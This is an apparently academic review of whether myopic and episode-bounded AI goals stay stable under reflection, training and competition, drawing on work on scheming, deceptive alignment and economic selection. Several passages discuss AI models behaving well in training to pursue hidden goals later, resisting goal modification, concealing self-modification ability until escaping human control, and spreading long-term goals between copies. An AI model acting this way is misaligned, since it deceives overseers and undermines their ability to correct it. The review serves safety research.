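# Do time-limited goals last? The stability of myopic and episode-bounded objectives under training and competition

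## What is a time-limited goal, and what would it mean for it to be stable?

A goal is time-limited if it depends only on what happens before some point in time. Consider a software agent that does one repair job a day for a company and gets an automatic score at the end of each job. It can leave a sloppy patch instead of a clean one, which earns one extra point today but loses ten points on tomorrow's job because something else breaks. An agent that cares only about today's score will leave the sloppy patch every time, even if it foresees the damage. What would make it start to care about tomorrow's score?

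In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger (2021) reduce the same kind of choice to pressing or not pressing a button, but their concern is deception rather than bad patches. A model with a goal its developers would not approve of can behave well during training, giving up what it could gain by acting on that goal immediately, and then pursue the goal once it is deployed. Seen that way, deception trades reward now for reward later. An agent that never makes such a trade seems to have no reason to deceive its trainers, so some researchers would like to build one, and they need to know whether its goal would stay time-limited.

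In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later, which requires a goal that extends past the current training episode. He put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent for goal-directed models that understand their own situation, are somewhat better than humans and are trained with the standard methods of the time. But a short horizon does not make an agent safe. An agent that wants only the reward on its present episode can still lie to get it, and a long episode allows worse behavior. Xu and Hubinger note that an agent could also have "do not press the button" as its myopic goal, and would then behave just like an agent holding off for the sake of later reward.

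### How a goal can weigh the future

In reinforcement learning a person or a program attaches a number, the reward, to what an agent does, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions which brought high reward become more likely. Most versions also count rewards that arrive later. They add them up into the return, multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

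G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ...

Basic policy-gradient training, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, reinforces each action in proportion to this return, according to *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Redwood Research's essay on models that pursue reward or something close to it. If each repair job counts as one step, the sloppy patch changes the return by 1 − 10γ. The patch loses 8 points at γ = 0.9, breaks even at γ = 0.1, and gains 1 point at γ = 0, where tomorrow's term vanishes. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls training at γ = 0 myopic optimization, in which the algorithm looks only for the action with the highest immediate reward. Xu and Hubinger's agents also have a discount factor of zero, though the paper calls it a "time discount rate of zero". In the usual sense, a zero discount rate would leave later reward at full value.

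The same symbol can describe the weights by which training reinforces actions or the weights inside the agent's own goal, and the two need not match. Here, an agent "cares" about an outcome if the prospect of it affects which action the agent picks.

Discounting reduces the weight on future rewards gradually, while a time limit drops it to zero at a cutoff, and the agent's behavior depends on whether that cutoff moves. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) formalizes the difference by letting the weight on a reward depend on both the time k when the agent chooses and the time t when the reward arrives. A fixed-deadline goal, which the paper calls a fixed lifetime, gives weight 1 to every reward before a set date m (t < m) and weight 0 to the rest. A rolling-window goal, which it calls a constant horizon, gives weight 1 as long as t − k < H, so the end of the window moves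 forward with the agent. If the repair agent has a deadline at the close of business on Friday, it makes clean patches from Monday to Thursday and a sloppy one on Friday, because the next job falls after the deadline. With a rolling window of two days, it makes clean patches every day, because tomorrow's job is always inside the window.

Rolling windows have a defect called time inconsistency, in which the plan that looks best today stops looking best tomorrow, though nothing unexpected has happened. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can collect a reward whenever it likes. The reward grows while the agent waits, and is worth 1/2 now, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two, and so on. With a window of two steps, the agent prefers to wait one step. When that step comes, the window has moved and the agent prefers to wait again, so it never collects anything. An agent that discounts at γ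 = 0.9 would wait two steps and take the 3/4. A fixed deadline avoids time inconsistency because the relative weight of any two future moments never changes. For this reason, *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), a paper on formal planning agents, takes the simple approach of giving its agents a lifetime of m steps, after which they care about nothing.

An episode-bounded goal gives weight only to what happens within the agent's current episode, which for the repair agent is today's job. In *Defining Myopia*, Demski (2019) defines this for each decision as giving weight 1 to rewards in the same episode and weight 0 to all others. During an episode, this works like a deadline. When the next episode begins, all the weight moves to it, so Monday's agent and Tuesday's agent have different goals even if they are the same program. A beyond-episode goal is any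 goal that gives weight to outcomes after the current episode or in other episodes.

### Where an episode ends

All of this depends on where the episode ends, which is harder to determine than it looks. Strictly, an episode is the stretch of activity whose consequences can affect the reward that reinforces the current action. Carlsmith calls this the incentivized episode, the period over which training pressures the model to optimize. Developers often use the word more loosely, for any natural-seeming unit they

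 choose to reward once it ends, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Carlsmith calls this the intuitive episode. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode cannot be longer than six months, because no update can have responded to anything that an action caused more than six months later. It may be much shorter.

Language models are first trained to predict text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, but the episode is longer than a single prediction. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the computation at one position feeds into the predictions at later positions, and the training signal from those later predictions flows back into it. Training therefore favors computation at one token that improves only predictions several tokens later. Treating each prediction as a separate episode would wrongly imply that nothing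 pushes the model to prepare for later tokens.

Redwood Research offers a more practical test, which defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current one. An episode can therefore cover part of a conversation transcript or span several transcripts. If developers train a model to do a task and then confess whether it cheated, and they score the confession separately, the work and the confession belong to different episodes. If developers instead pool the work from many transcripts into one shared score, all of that work belongs to one episode.

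Carlsmith concedes that his concept of an episode is unclear in some cases. Suppose a supervisor predicts at noon how many gold coins an action will bring by evening, and bases the reward on that prediction. If the supervisor predicts well, the update reflects the evening's outcome before it happens. Carlsmith counts only consequences that occur before the update and influence it, so by his definition this episode ends at noon. That is a stipulation, and a different one would be defensible. The choice matters because rewarding predicted usefulness is one way for developers to get far-sighted work out of short episodes.

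### Short-sighted training and short-sighted agents

Myopic training reinforces each action based only on its near-term consequences, while myopic cognition is reasoning that gives no weight to later consequences. Xu and Hubinger are concerned with the cognition, and they hold that myopic training might produce it but is not enough to ensure it. They admit that it is unclear precisely what myopic cognition is.

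In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers train a model to get as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. A model that wants as many coins as possible in those ten minutes and a model that wants as many as possible over all time may well collect the same coins in that window, in which case they earn the same reward. Nothing that happens after the tenth minute affects the training updates, so they put no direct pressure on the model either to care about later coins or to stop caring about them. Which goal the model ends up with then depends on something else, perhaps on which is simpler. Carlsmith cites people as a precedent. Evolution has run for only a few billion years and cannot have selected for effects a trillion years away, yet some people try to shape the future on that scale.

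Good behavior in training may not help to distinguish a model with a time-limited goal from one with a longer-range goal. Demski observes that an agent gains nothing by looking past the current episode when nothing carries over to the next. If the company wiped the repair agent's changes every night, the sloppy patch would do no harm the next day, and an agent with a long-range goal would leave it in place as readily as an agent with a short-range one. The two agents behave differently only where today's action can affect tomorrow's reward, so Xu and Hubinger built their button to link one episode to the next, which would allow a longer-range goal to show in the agent's behavior.

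An agent's goal horizon is the point in time after which outcomes stop mattering to it. This differs from its planning horizon, which is how far ahead it reasons. Suppose an agent is asked to write a thirty-year pension plan, which a reviewer will score the same afternoon. To score well, the agent must reason about interest rates and retirements decades away, but its goal may end with the score. A chess program that searches six moves ahead has a planning horizon shorter than its goal horizon, because the result it aims for may be forty moves away.

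Farquhar and colleagues build on this gap. They note that a model trained only to predict the next token still writes coherent paragraphs. Similarly, they argue, an agent under myopic optimization can know how to set up a trick for a later step but have no reason to do it, because the algorithm does not optimize for the later reward. This argument is about the training objective. They say the method removes an incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise create, but does not guarantee that the agent will avoid multi-step tricks, since it may have picked up other aims elsewhere.

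### Three senses of stability

Suppose that after six months the repair agent no longer leaves sloppy patches. Quite different histories could lie behind this.

The agent may have changed its own goal. An agent that can edit its code, or write the instructions its successors will run on, might consider whether adopting a different goal would better serve its present one. A goal is stable on reflection if a competent agent that has it would choose not to change it. Demski suspects that in many cases a system will modify itself to be more consistent. If he is right, an agent is more likely to change a goal with a rolling window than one with a fixed deadline.

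Training may also change the goal, whatever the agent would prefer, because it alters the model's parameters to raise reward. A goal is stable under training if further training leaves its time limit in place. Developers can also compare whole trained models and keep or copy the better ones, and this outer loop adds a pressure that ordinary updates may lack. Stability on reflection doesn't protect a goal from these changes. An agent with a Friday deadline might be content with it and still have no reason to resist retraining that will change the goal on Saturday.

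The original agent may also have been replaced. Say the company started with fifty agents, a few of them with longer horizons, and kept renewing the ones whose repairs held up. The agents with longer horizons would then make up a larger share of the population, even though no agent's goal had changed. A goal is stable under competition if the agents that have it persist among rivals that do not. Long-range goals can also spread from one agent to another, so such a goal might need to arise only once. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how one running copy of a deployed model might take up an ambitious long-term goal and pass it to other copies through persistent memory or shared context.

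The agent may also start making clean patches without any change in its goal. If the company starts to compute Monday's score on Tuesday evening, the next day's damage falls inside the episode, and an agent that still wants only the reward on its current episode will patch cleanly. How far ahead such a goal reaches depends on how long the agent takes its episode to be. Redwood Research notes that seizing control is a far more plausible route to reward for an agent that regards its whole deployment as one episode than for one that expects its reward after a single small task. Someone with a longer view may also be rewarding the agent today for clean work. Its behavior alone would not distinguish this from a change of goal until the rewards stopped and the sloppy patches came back.

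## Would an agent with a time-limited goal change that goal itself?

Arguments about whether an agent would change its own goal usually start from the claim that capable agents protect their final goals, the things they want for their own sake. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) predicted that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their utility functions, the formulas by which they rank outcomes, from modification. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books until a mutation or a malicious suggestion gives it the goal of burning them. The agent has a reason to prevent this change, because its later self would work against everything it now wants. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls this tendency to preserve final goals goal-content integrity, and explains that an agent is more likely to achieve its present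 final goals if it still has them later.

The argument depends on the agent's later actions affecting something it cares about now, and a deadline limits how many of those actions do. Suppose the repair agent cares about everything up to the close of business on Friday, and its work is worth 10 points a day. Someone plans to give it a different goal, under which it would do no repairs. The agent would lose 30 points if the change took effect on Wednesday morning, 10 points if it took effect on Friday morning, and nothing if it took effect on Saturday. Its reason to resist the change shrinks as the deadline approaches and disappears once the deadline passes.

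The agent would not gain from extending the deadline by a week, either. If the extension took effect on Friday morning, the agent would leave a clean patch that day to protect the next job, and would lose 1 point under its current goal. If it took effect on Saturday, the agent would neither lose nor gain. The agent therefore has no reason to change a fixed-deadline goal itself, but after the deadline it also has no reason to protect that goal from changes by others. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* presumes that the agent retires at that point. If nobody retires it, a capable program remains that would not object to receiving a new goal.

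Bostrom points out that an agent that cared only about its home planet would still have reason to collect resources from the rest of the universe, because it could use them to build better computers or defenses at home. A time limit is different. If an agent's goal ends on Friday, resources that arrive after Friday come too late to help, so adopting a longer horizon would not serve its present goal.

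### Judging the future by the present goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalize the argument for goal preservation in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step, their agent can choose both an action and the utility function it will have at the next step. It can make any modification at any time, which deliberately overestimates what a real system could do. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of modifying itself and evaluates the future with its current utility function.

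In one example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to install a utility function that always returns 1. Its mistake is to score the future by the goal it would have after the change, and the same mistake would make a longer horizon attractive. The repair agent's current goal assigns 0 points to next week whatever the agent does, while a goal that also counted next week would assign 50 points to five more days of repairs. An agent that scored the future by the new goal would therefore extend its horizon, but one that used its current goal would have no reason to.

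*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) concludes that its formal agent will not choose to modify either its utility function or its temporal discount. The paper considers it reasonable for an agent to modify itself only if doing so strictly increases value, since a change that brings no improvement isn't worth the effort. Once an agent's deadline has passed, every possible goal scores zero by the old one, so only this tie-breaking rule keeps the old goal in place. Everitt and colleagues prove a stronger result, that all optimal policies for a well-designed agent are essentially non-modifying, but it gives no more protection here because every policy is optimal after the deadline.

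A very small reward could therefore persuade an agent with a deadline to change its goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a few unusual situations in which a system would agree to such a change. A very poor system, for instance, might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products. An agent whose goal ends on Friday would not have to be poor to accept. If the marketer offers it half a point on Thursday to adopt the new goal on Saturday, it gains half a point and gives up nothing it cares about, just as it would if it sold an asset that pays out after Friday.

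An agent can also gain time without changing its goal if its deadline is badly specified. Omohundro's talk describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its utility function refers to the register, the robot can increase the number and stop playing chess. Likewise, if the repair agent's deadline refers to the reading of a computer clock, the agent can gain time by holding the clock back. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) considers an extreme version in which an agent travels at close to the speed of light, or stays near a black hole, to alter how much time passes for it.

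### When the window moves

Unlike an agent with a fixed deadline, an agent with a rolling window has a reason to change its goal. The economist Robert Strotz analyzed the underlying problem, time inconsistency, in 1955. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) restates his finding that the rate at which someone would trade consumption at one future date for consumption at another stays the same as time passes only if the discount function is exponential, as it is with a constant γ. Any other discount function that depends only on the delay will in general make the agent time-inconsistent.

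Lattimore and Hutter extend this result to agents whose weights can change as they age. Such an agent is time-consistent if and only if, at every later time, its weights on the remaining dates are a constant multiple of the weights it gave those dates at time 1. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 1 to the present period and the next one, and 0 to all later periods. Its weights on dates 2 and 3 are 1 and 0 at time 1, but 1 and 1 at time 2. The second pair is not a constant multiple of the first, so the agent is time-inconsistent.

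A trader could exploit this. Suppose the agent holds a ticket that pays 3 units at time 3. At time 1, that payout lies outside the window, so the ticket is worthless to the agent, and it pays 0.5 units to swap it for a ticket that pays 1 unit at time 2. At time 2, just before the payout, the window has moved to include time 3, and the agent pays another 0.5 to swap back. It now has its original ticket back and has lost 1 unit in fees. This is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one but that together leave it worse off. Compared with keeping the ticket all along, the trades cost the agent 1 unit by its weights at time 1 and 0.5 by its weights at time 2.

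If the agent foresaw this at time 1, it could judge its options only by its present window, which covers times 1 and 2.

| Choice at time 1 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Value by the present window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the ticket | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Swap, and swap back later | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −1 |
| Swap, and bind the later self not to swap back | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Extend the window to time 3, and so keep the ticket | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

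The agent does best by rewriting its goal so that at time 2 it still gives weight only to times 1 and 2. Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent can make any set of weights time-consistent by continuing to use the weights it started with. A longer window would also prevent the two swaps, but the agent would then end up with 3 units at time 3, which have no value under its present goal. So it replaces its moving window with a fixed deadline at the end of time 2. From time 3 on, it is indifferent to a change of goal, like the repair agent on Saturday.

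People who bind themselves often do so for the opposite reason, to make their later selves more patient. Miller and Yampolskiy describe an agent that divides the value of a payment by one plus the number of days until it arrives, a form of hyperbolic discounting. On Tuesday it will choose between 16 units that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these options are worth 8 and 10 to the agent, so it prefers to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so it takes the smaller payment. On Monday, therefore, it would like to bind its Tuesday self to wait.

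Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that a hyperbolic discounter could freeze the weights it now gives to each period. If it did, then m periods after the change it would divide the value of something t periods away by 1 + t + m. Immediately after the change, the next period counts half as much as the present one. Nine periods later, the next period counts 10/11 as much. This change makes a hyperbolic discounter more and more patient, but it gives an agent with a rolling window a fixed cutoff date. So even if capable agents tend to make themselves consistent, their horizons will not necessarily grow.

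*Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009), a paper on financial decisions, contains an opposing argument. According to the paper, an investor who considers what they will do tomorrow must consider behavior up to tomorrow's horizon, which lies one day beyond today's. They may as well use the further horizon now, and repeating this step pushes the horizon into the distant future. But an agent can predict a later choice without caring about what motivates it, so its planning horizon can grow while its goal horizon stays the same. To foresee that it will swap back at time 2, the ticket holder has to know that it will then want the payout at time 3, but it does not have to want that payout now.

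### How much pressure is there to repair the window?

An agent can avoid the worst losses just by predicting its own later choices. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) follows Strotz in describing a naive agent, which makes a new best plan at every moment. A sophisticated agent instead looks for a plan that none of its future selves would want to abandon. A sophisticated ticket holder that cannot bind itself refuses the first swap because it foresees the second fee. It keeps its rolling window and avoids the money pump, but it misses the 0.5 units it could have gained by binding itself.

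The same method helps the agent that kept waiting for a growing reward and never collected it. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent's successive selves as players in a game and work backward from what the later players will do. With a window of two steps, the agent can then collect 2/3 after one step. Such games can have several solutions that are worth different amounts to the players, and Lattimore and Hutter consider this another reason to give agents time-consistent goals from the start.

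Omohundro expects more pressure toward consistency than this. In his talk, he says competitors and natural selection create pressure to fix only the weaknesses that somebody currently exploits, whereas a self-improving system would look for every weakness it might have and remove those that don't take too many resources to fix. Bostrom is more cautious. He notes that agents with incoherent beliefs lose little if they do not expect to meet clever bookmakers or if they refuse to bet. The same seems true of agents with moving windows. Lattimore and Hutter observe that programs with a fixed search depth are common in zero-sum games and seem rarely to suffer from serious inconsistency. They also prove that small differences between an agent's successive weights lead to only small losses.

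Miller and Yampolskiy list other reasons why an agent might leave an inconsistent goal alone. Its creators may have blocked such changes, or the agent may dislike changing itself. It might also control its later self in other ways, for instance by reducing that self's intelligence or corrupting its information so that deferring to the earlier plan becomes the safest choice. Finally, the agent might hide its ability to modify itself until it has escaped human control. This last reason hardly applies to an agent with a short window, which would gain nothing from escaping after the window ended.

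Episode-bounded goals are different again. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an agent cannot, by definition, accept its later self making choices that its present self objects to. That is true as long as the agent's present weights cover the period in dispute. Suppose instead that the ticket holder cares only about its current episode, and that times 1 and 2 form one episode and times 3 and 4 the next. It makes the first swap and collects its unit at time 2. It never pays to swap back, because the episode still ends after time 2. At time 3 it has a new goal, but its old goal gave no weight to anything that happens then.

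This goal is still inconsistent by Lattimore and Hutter's test, since no multiple of 0 is 1. But its regret is zero by their measure, which is the value an agent loses, by its original weights, because it later changes its plans. Monday's repair agent therefore has no reason to constrain Tuesday's, unless it adopts a decision theory that lets agents in separate episodes bargain with each other. It also has no reason to make sure that Tuesday's agent cares only about Tuesday.

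### Would reflection remove the boundary?

Even if an agent loses nothing by keeping a time limit, it might drop the limit because it seems arbitrary for a repair to matter at one minute to five on Friday but not at one minute past. The philosopher Derek Parfit describes a man with a similarly odd preference in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a passage that Bostrom quotes. The man cares about his future in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. When planning ahead, he would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, although once Tuesday arrives he minds the suffering as much as anyone would.

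Parfit considered Future-Tuesday indifference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that but maintains that the man could still be intelligent, because he could be excellent at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve his ends. In 2009, the philosopher Sharon Street argued that the preference is coherent. If she is right, an agent could think as clearly as possible about an odd boundary in its goal and still keep it.

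The man in Parfit's example has an arbitrary preference that also causes him a practical problem. On Monday he would pay to move a mild pain from Wednesday to Tuesday, even if the move made it far worse, and on Tuesday he would pay to move it back. Like the ticket holder, he could lose money because his preferences change. An agent with a fixed deadline does not have this problem. Its deadline may be just as arbitrary, but the deadline does not make the agent any worse at getting what it wants before Friday, so better reasoning about means and ends would not lead the agent to remove it.

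To change its time-limited goal, an agent would need some further wish, such as a wish to have goals that it can justify. Bostrom's exceptions to goal-content integrity include agents with final goals about their own goals, such as to be motivated by compassion. Language models could plausibly pick up such wishes from human writing, in which people often object to arbitrary distinctions and to selfishness. A model that thought about its goal for long enough might decide that nothing important separates one episode from the next. It might come to sympathize with instances of itself in other episodes, or conclude that caring only about its own reward is indefensible.

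A comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* predicts that long-term values are likely to win out as a model reasons for more steps. One possible explanation is that a model may have both long-term and episode-bounded goals. The long-term goals would give it a reason to influence which goals it has later, while the episode-bounded goals would not. Over many rounds of reflection, the long-term goals might therefore gain influence with little resistance. But this assumes that goals inside a model can compete in this way, and nobody has shown that reflection has this effect on episode-bounded goals.

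Even if a time boundary is coherent, as Street argues, a trained model might not keep it. Bostrom's thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal is also only about what is possible. He notes that people often let their goals drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those goals are. The argument from arbitrariness is probably most relevant to models that are similarly unsure of their goals. A model with a definite goal that ends on Friday would have little reason to act on the argument, but a model still working out its goals might find one without the time limit more convincing.

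### Building a successor that looks further ahead

An agent that keeps its own time limit can still build another agent with a long-range goal. Omohundro expects systems to create proxy agents that promote their goals. He also suggests that a system unable or unwilling to change its own code might use proxies to get around the restriction. Normally the builder would want the proxy to share its goals. An agent with a deadline wants this only until the deadline, so it will choose whichever design best serves its own goal before then.

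In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger require that an agent with a suitably limited decision theory never turn itself into another kind of agent or create one. They make this a separate requirement because an agent can make myopic choices itself and still benefit from building an agent that doesn't. Likewise, an agent with a time-limited goal can benefit from building one with a longer horizon.

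An agent with a time-limited goal could benefit from building a far-sighted successor if it is rewarded immediately for long-lasting results. Suppose the company asks the repair agent to build a maintenance program, and a reviewer scores it the same evening on how well it is likely to run over the next year. Suppose too that only a program that aims for good results over the whole year will actually run well. Building it takes 3 points' worth of effort and earns a score of 10, for a gain of 7. A program that merely looks right takes 1 point's worth of effort and also earns 10, unless the reviewer recognizes it as a fake and gives it 0. If the reviewer does so with probability p, the fake's expected gain is 10(1 − p) − 1, so the agent builds the far-sighted program if p is greater than 0.2.

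A builder that cares only about this evening's score would therefore be more likely to produce a successor with a long-range goal if it had a better reviewer. The example assumes that no other design would run well. But a program can plan for a year without caring about the year, as the agent with the pension plan did, and the builder would choose such a program if it earned the same score for less effort.

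Other people may also pay for a commitment that outlasts the agent's goal. Bostrom observes that an agent can miss out on good deals if its partners do not trust it to keep its side. To win their trust, it might adopt honoring its commitments as a final goal and let them verify that it has done so. Suppose a customer will pay the repair agent 5 points on Thursday for a guarantee that lasts a month. The guarantee is worth very little if the agent stops caring on Friday, but the agent could give a successor, or even itself, the final goal of honoring it. If all the work falls after Friday, the agent earns 5 points and loses nothing by its present goal. In such a case, an agent with a deadline gains by extending its own horizon, provided that the customer can inspect its goals.

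The agent might also use a far-sighted helper because it is the best one available. Suppose the helper could do 13 points' worth of repairs a day but gives up 2 of them to prepare for the following week. The remaining 11 are still more than the 10 the repair agent would manage alone, so it hands over the work. The repair agent ignores any influence the helper gains for later. It also wouldn't work on a way to shut the helper down on Saturday unless someone rewarded it for that before Friday's deadline.

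## What happens to time-limited agents that compete with longer-sighted ones?

An agent with a deadline can profit by selling assets that will outlast the deadline. Suppose the repair agent owns an asset that pays 1 unit at the end of every period forever, but its goal covers only the next three payments, so the asset is worth 3 to it. A patient agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values the same payments at 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9. Both agents gain from a sale at any price between 3 and 9, and at a price of 6, each gains 3 by its own valuation.

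The repair agent spends the 6 units before its deadline and then owns nothing, while the buyer collects 1 unit a period forever. The agent received twice what the asset was worth to it, and it never regrets the sale because its goal gives no weight to the later payments, though an onlooker who cares about those payments would see a terrible bargain. The trade therefore gives the agent no reason to fix its goal, whereas the ticket holder in the money pump had a reason because it lost units it cared about.

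The two agents could do even better by splitting the asset. Until its deadline, the repair agent is the more patient of the two, since it gives full weight to each of the next three payments while the patient agent discounts them to 2.44 in total. So the repair agent should keep those three and sell the right to the later ones, which is worth nothing to it and 6.56 to the patient agent.

An agent with a rolling window of three payments would also sell the whole asset for 6, but one period later it would want the asset back. The asset would again be worth 3 to the agent, and the buyer would not sell it for less than 9.

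### How wealth moves to patient savers

Wealth can move in the same direction without such a sale, because some agents save more than others. Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that the most patient households will end up with all of an economy's capital. *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) proved this in a formal model.

The result depends on falling returns. As households save, capital becomes more plentiful and earns less interest. A household with a discount factor of 0.5 needs interest of 100 percent a period to keep its wealth steady, because it values one unit now as much as two units next period. A household with a discount factor of 0.9 needs only about 11 percent, so it keeps saving long after the first household has begun to run down its capital. Hayashi explains that if interest stayed constant, households would generally split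 into two classes, one whose wealth fell toward zero or bare subsistence and another whose wealth grew without limit.

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, show that a saver with logarithmic utility, for whom each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value, consumes a fraction 1 − β of its wealth each period and invests the rest, where β is its discount factor. A saver with a discount factor of 0.5 therefore invests half its wealth, and one with a discount factor of 0.9 invests nine tenths. If both earn a return of R on each unit invested, their wealth is multiplied each period by 0.5R and 0.9R respectively. The longer-sighted saver's wealth therefore grows by a factor of 1.8 relative to the other's every period, whatever R is.

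If the two savers start with equal wealth, the patient one has 19 times as much as the impatient one after five periods and 357 times as much after ten. If the impatient saver started with a thousand times as much as the patient one, it would lose its lead in the twelfth period. It can fall behind without becoming poorer, since at R = 2 its wealth stays constant while its share of the total shrinks.

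A time limit affects saving differently from a low discount factor. An agent with logarithmic utility that gives equal weight to the present period and the next n − 1, and none to later periods, will consume 1/n of its wealth now.

| Agent's goal | Share of wealth saved each period |
|---|---|
| Discount factor of 0.5 | 50% |
| Discount factor of 0.9 | 90% |
| Rolling window of 3 periods | 67% |
| Rolling window of 20 periods | 95% |
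| Fixed deadline, 20 periods left | 95% at first, falling to 0% in the last period |

The agent with the fixed deadline saves more than the agent with a discount factor of 0.9 until ten periods remain. After that it saves less, and it finishes with nothing. The agent with a rolling window of 20 periods never reaches an end, so it keeps saving 95 percent and gradually acquires nearly all the wealth, even though it ignores everything beyond its window and the discounting agent gives some weight to every future period. The outcome depends on how much each agent saves, and an agent with a long enough rolling window can save more than one with no time limit.

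### When patience is not enough

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extend the analysis to traders who also disagree about what will happen. They consider allocations in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. In any such allocation, they find, only discount factors and beliefs determine which consumers survive. Their 2008 survey gives a simple version for a market in which the same chances apply independently in every period. Each trader has a survival index:

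s = log β − I

The term I measures how far the trader's probabilities are from the true ones and equals 0 if they are correct. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning its consumption tends to zero.

Patience can make up for a large error. Suppose the traders bet on a fair coin. A trader with a discount factor of 0.5 who knows the coin is fair has an index of −0.69. A trader with a discount factor of 0.9 who believes it lands heads 90 percent of the time has an index of −0.62. The patient trader therefore drives out the better-informed one, and prices settle at the patient trader's mistaken odds. If the patient trader put the chance of heads at 95 percent, its index would be −0.94 and it would be driven out instead.

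Every trader in this model lives forever and has a discount factor β above 0, so none has a deadline. But log β falls without limit as β approaches 0, so a trader that gives almost no weight to the future will lose to nearly any other trader.

These results require complete markets, in which traders can buy and sell claims on every future date and every possible event. Becker's households do not have such markets. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* explains that the standard version of the model does not let them borrow against their future wages. An impatient household therefore loses its capital but can still live on what it earns. With complete markets, it would choose to sell its future wages too, just as the repair agent chose to sell its asset, and would eventually have almost nothing to consume.

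New arrivals can also prevent the most patient agents from owning everything. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin study an economy where new agents keep arriving with no wealth. In some cases the most patient agents still end up with all the capital, but in others less patient agents hold some of it permanently.

If markets are incomplete, mistaken beliefs can even help a trader survive. Blume and Easley's survey describes a market with a single asset that doubles the money invested in it. One trader knows this, while another, equally patient, believes that the asset triples it. The optimist therefore saves more, and within ten periods the informed trader's share of their combined wealth falls from one half to less than 2 percent. The informed trader can't bet against the optimist because no other asset exists. In a similar example with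 a second asset that makes such bets possible, the optimist's share shrinks toward zero instead.

The survey's results also require the total amount of goods to stay within fixed limits. In an economy that grows without limit, survival depends on how strongly each trader prefers even consumption over time. For example, a patient trader with a discount factor of 0.9 and a utility of −1/c from consuming c prefers even consumption more strongly than a trader with logarithmic utility. Because it expects to be much richer later, it spends more now. By Blume and Easley's formula, it loses to a logarithmic trader with a discount factor of 0.5 if the economy grows by more than a factor of 1.8 each period.

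Agents that pursue their own goals well may not be the ones that last. The survey reports a result by Dutta and Radner that firms that maximize their expected discounted dividends almost surely fail within a finite time, while firms that follow other rules have some chance of surviving forever.

### Why natural selection can favor impatience

Biologists and economists have also asked why people discount the future if evolution favors whoever leaves the most descendants in the long run. One answer, from *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (Rogers, 1994), is that people save partly for their children, who share only half their genes. For example, a gene might lead a mother to give up a benefit now so that her daughter will receive one when she reaches the same age. If the gene is rare, the daughter has about a one in two chance of carrying it, so the later benefit must be twice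 as large for the gene to break even.

In a population of constant size, this implies a discount rate of ln 2 per generation. Rogers uses a generation length of 28.9 years, from data on Taiwan in 1906, and gets about 2.4 percent a year, close to long-term interest rates. Once he allows for uncertainty about which relative will benefit, the rate varies with age. A woman of 20 should value a benefit she will receive at 40 at about half its face value. Because these rates change with her age and not with the length of the delay alone, her preferences do not reverse as the date approaches, which makes her time-consistent, unlike an agent with a rolling window.

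Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment under the same title, accept the biological approach but reject the predicted interest rate. A 20-year-old mother and a 30-year-old mother can each save for a newborn daughter who will benefit when she reaches her mother's present age, but the first must wait 20 years and the second 30. If each needs her savings to double, the first needs an annual rate of about 3.5 percent and the second about 2.3 percent, and a single market rate cannot match both. Robson and Szentes also object that Rogers treats all children as alike, though children who receive more from their parents have better prospects.

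A more general reason for impatience is that descendants can have descendants of their own. Suppose an agent can make two copies of itself now or three next period. If the number of copies stays constant after that, it ends up with more by waiting. But if every copy doubles each period, the two early copies will be four by the time a more patient rival makes three.

Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, derive the exact discount rate that selection favors when members of a population face independent risks. It equals the population growth rate plus the death rate, so growth of 2 percent a year and a death rate of 1 percent lead to a discount rate of 3 percent. A higher death rate for everyone leaves the discount rate unchanged, because it reduces population growth by the same amount.

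This rate seems too low for people. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates of annual death rates between 1 and 4 percent for most of human evolution, with population growth near zero. Yet studies of modern subjects have found discount rates as high as 12 to 20 percent. Robson and Samuelson suggest that shared disasters, such as epidemics or droughts, explain part of the gap. A population that doubles in half of all periods and halves in the other half does not grow in the long run, but its average growth factor is 1.25. If the shocks affect all ages equally, selection favors discounting as if the population grew by 25 percent every period.

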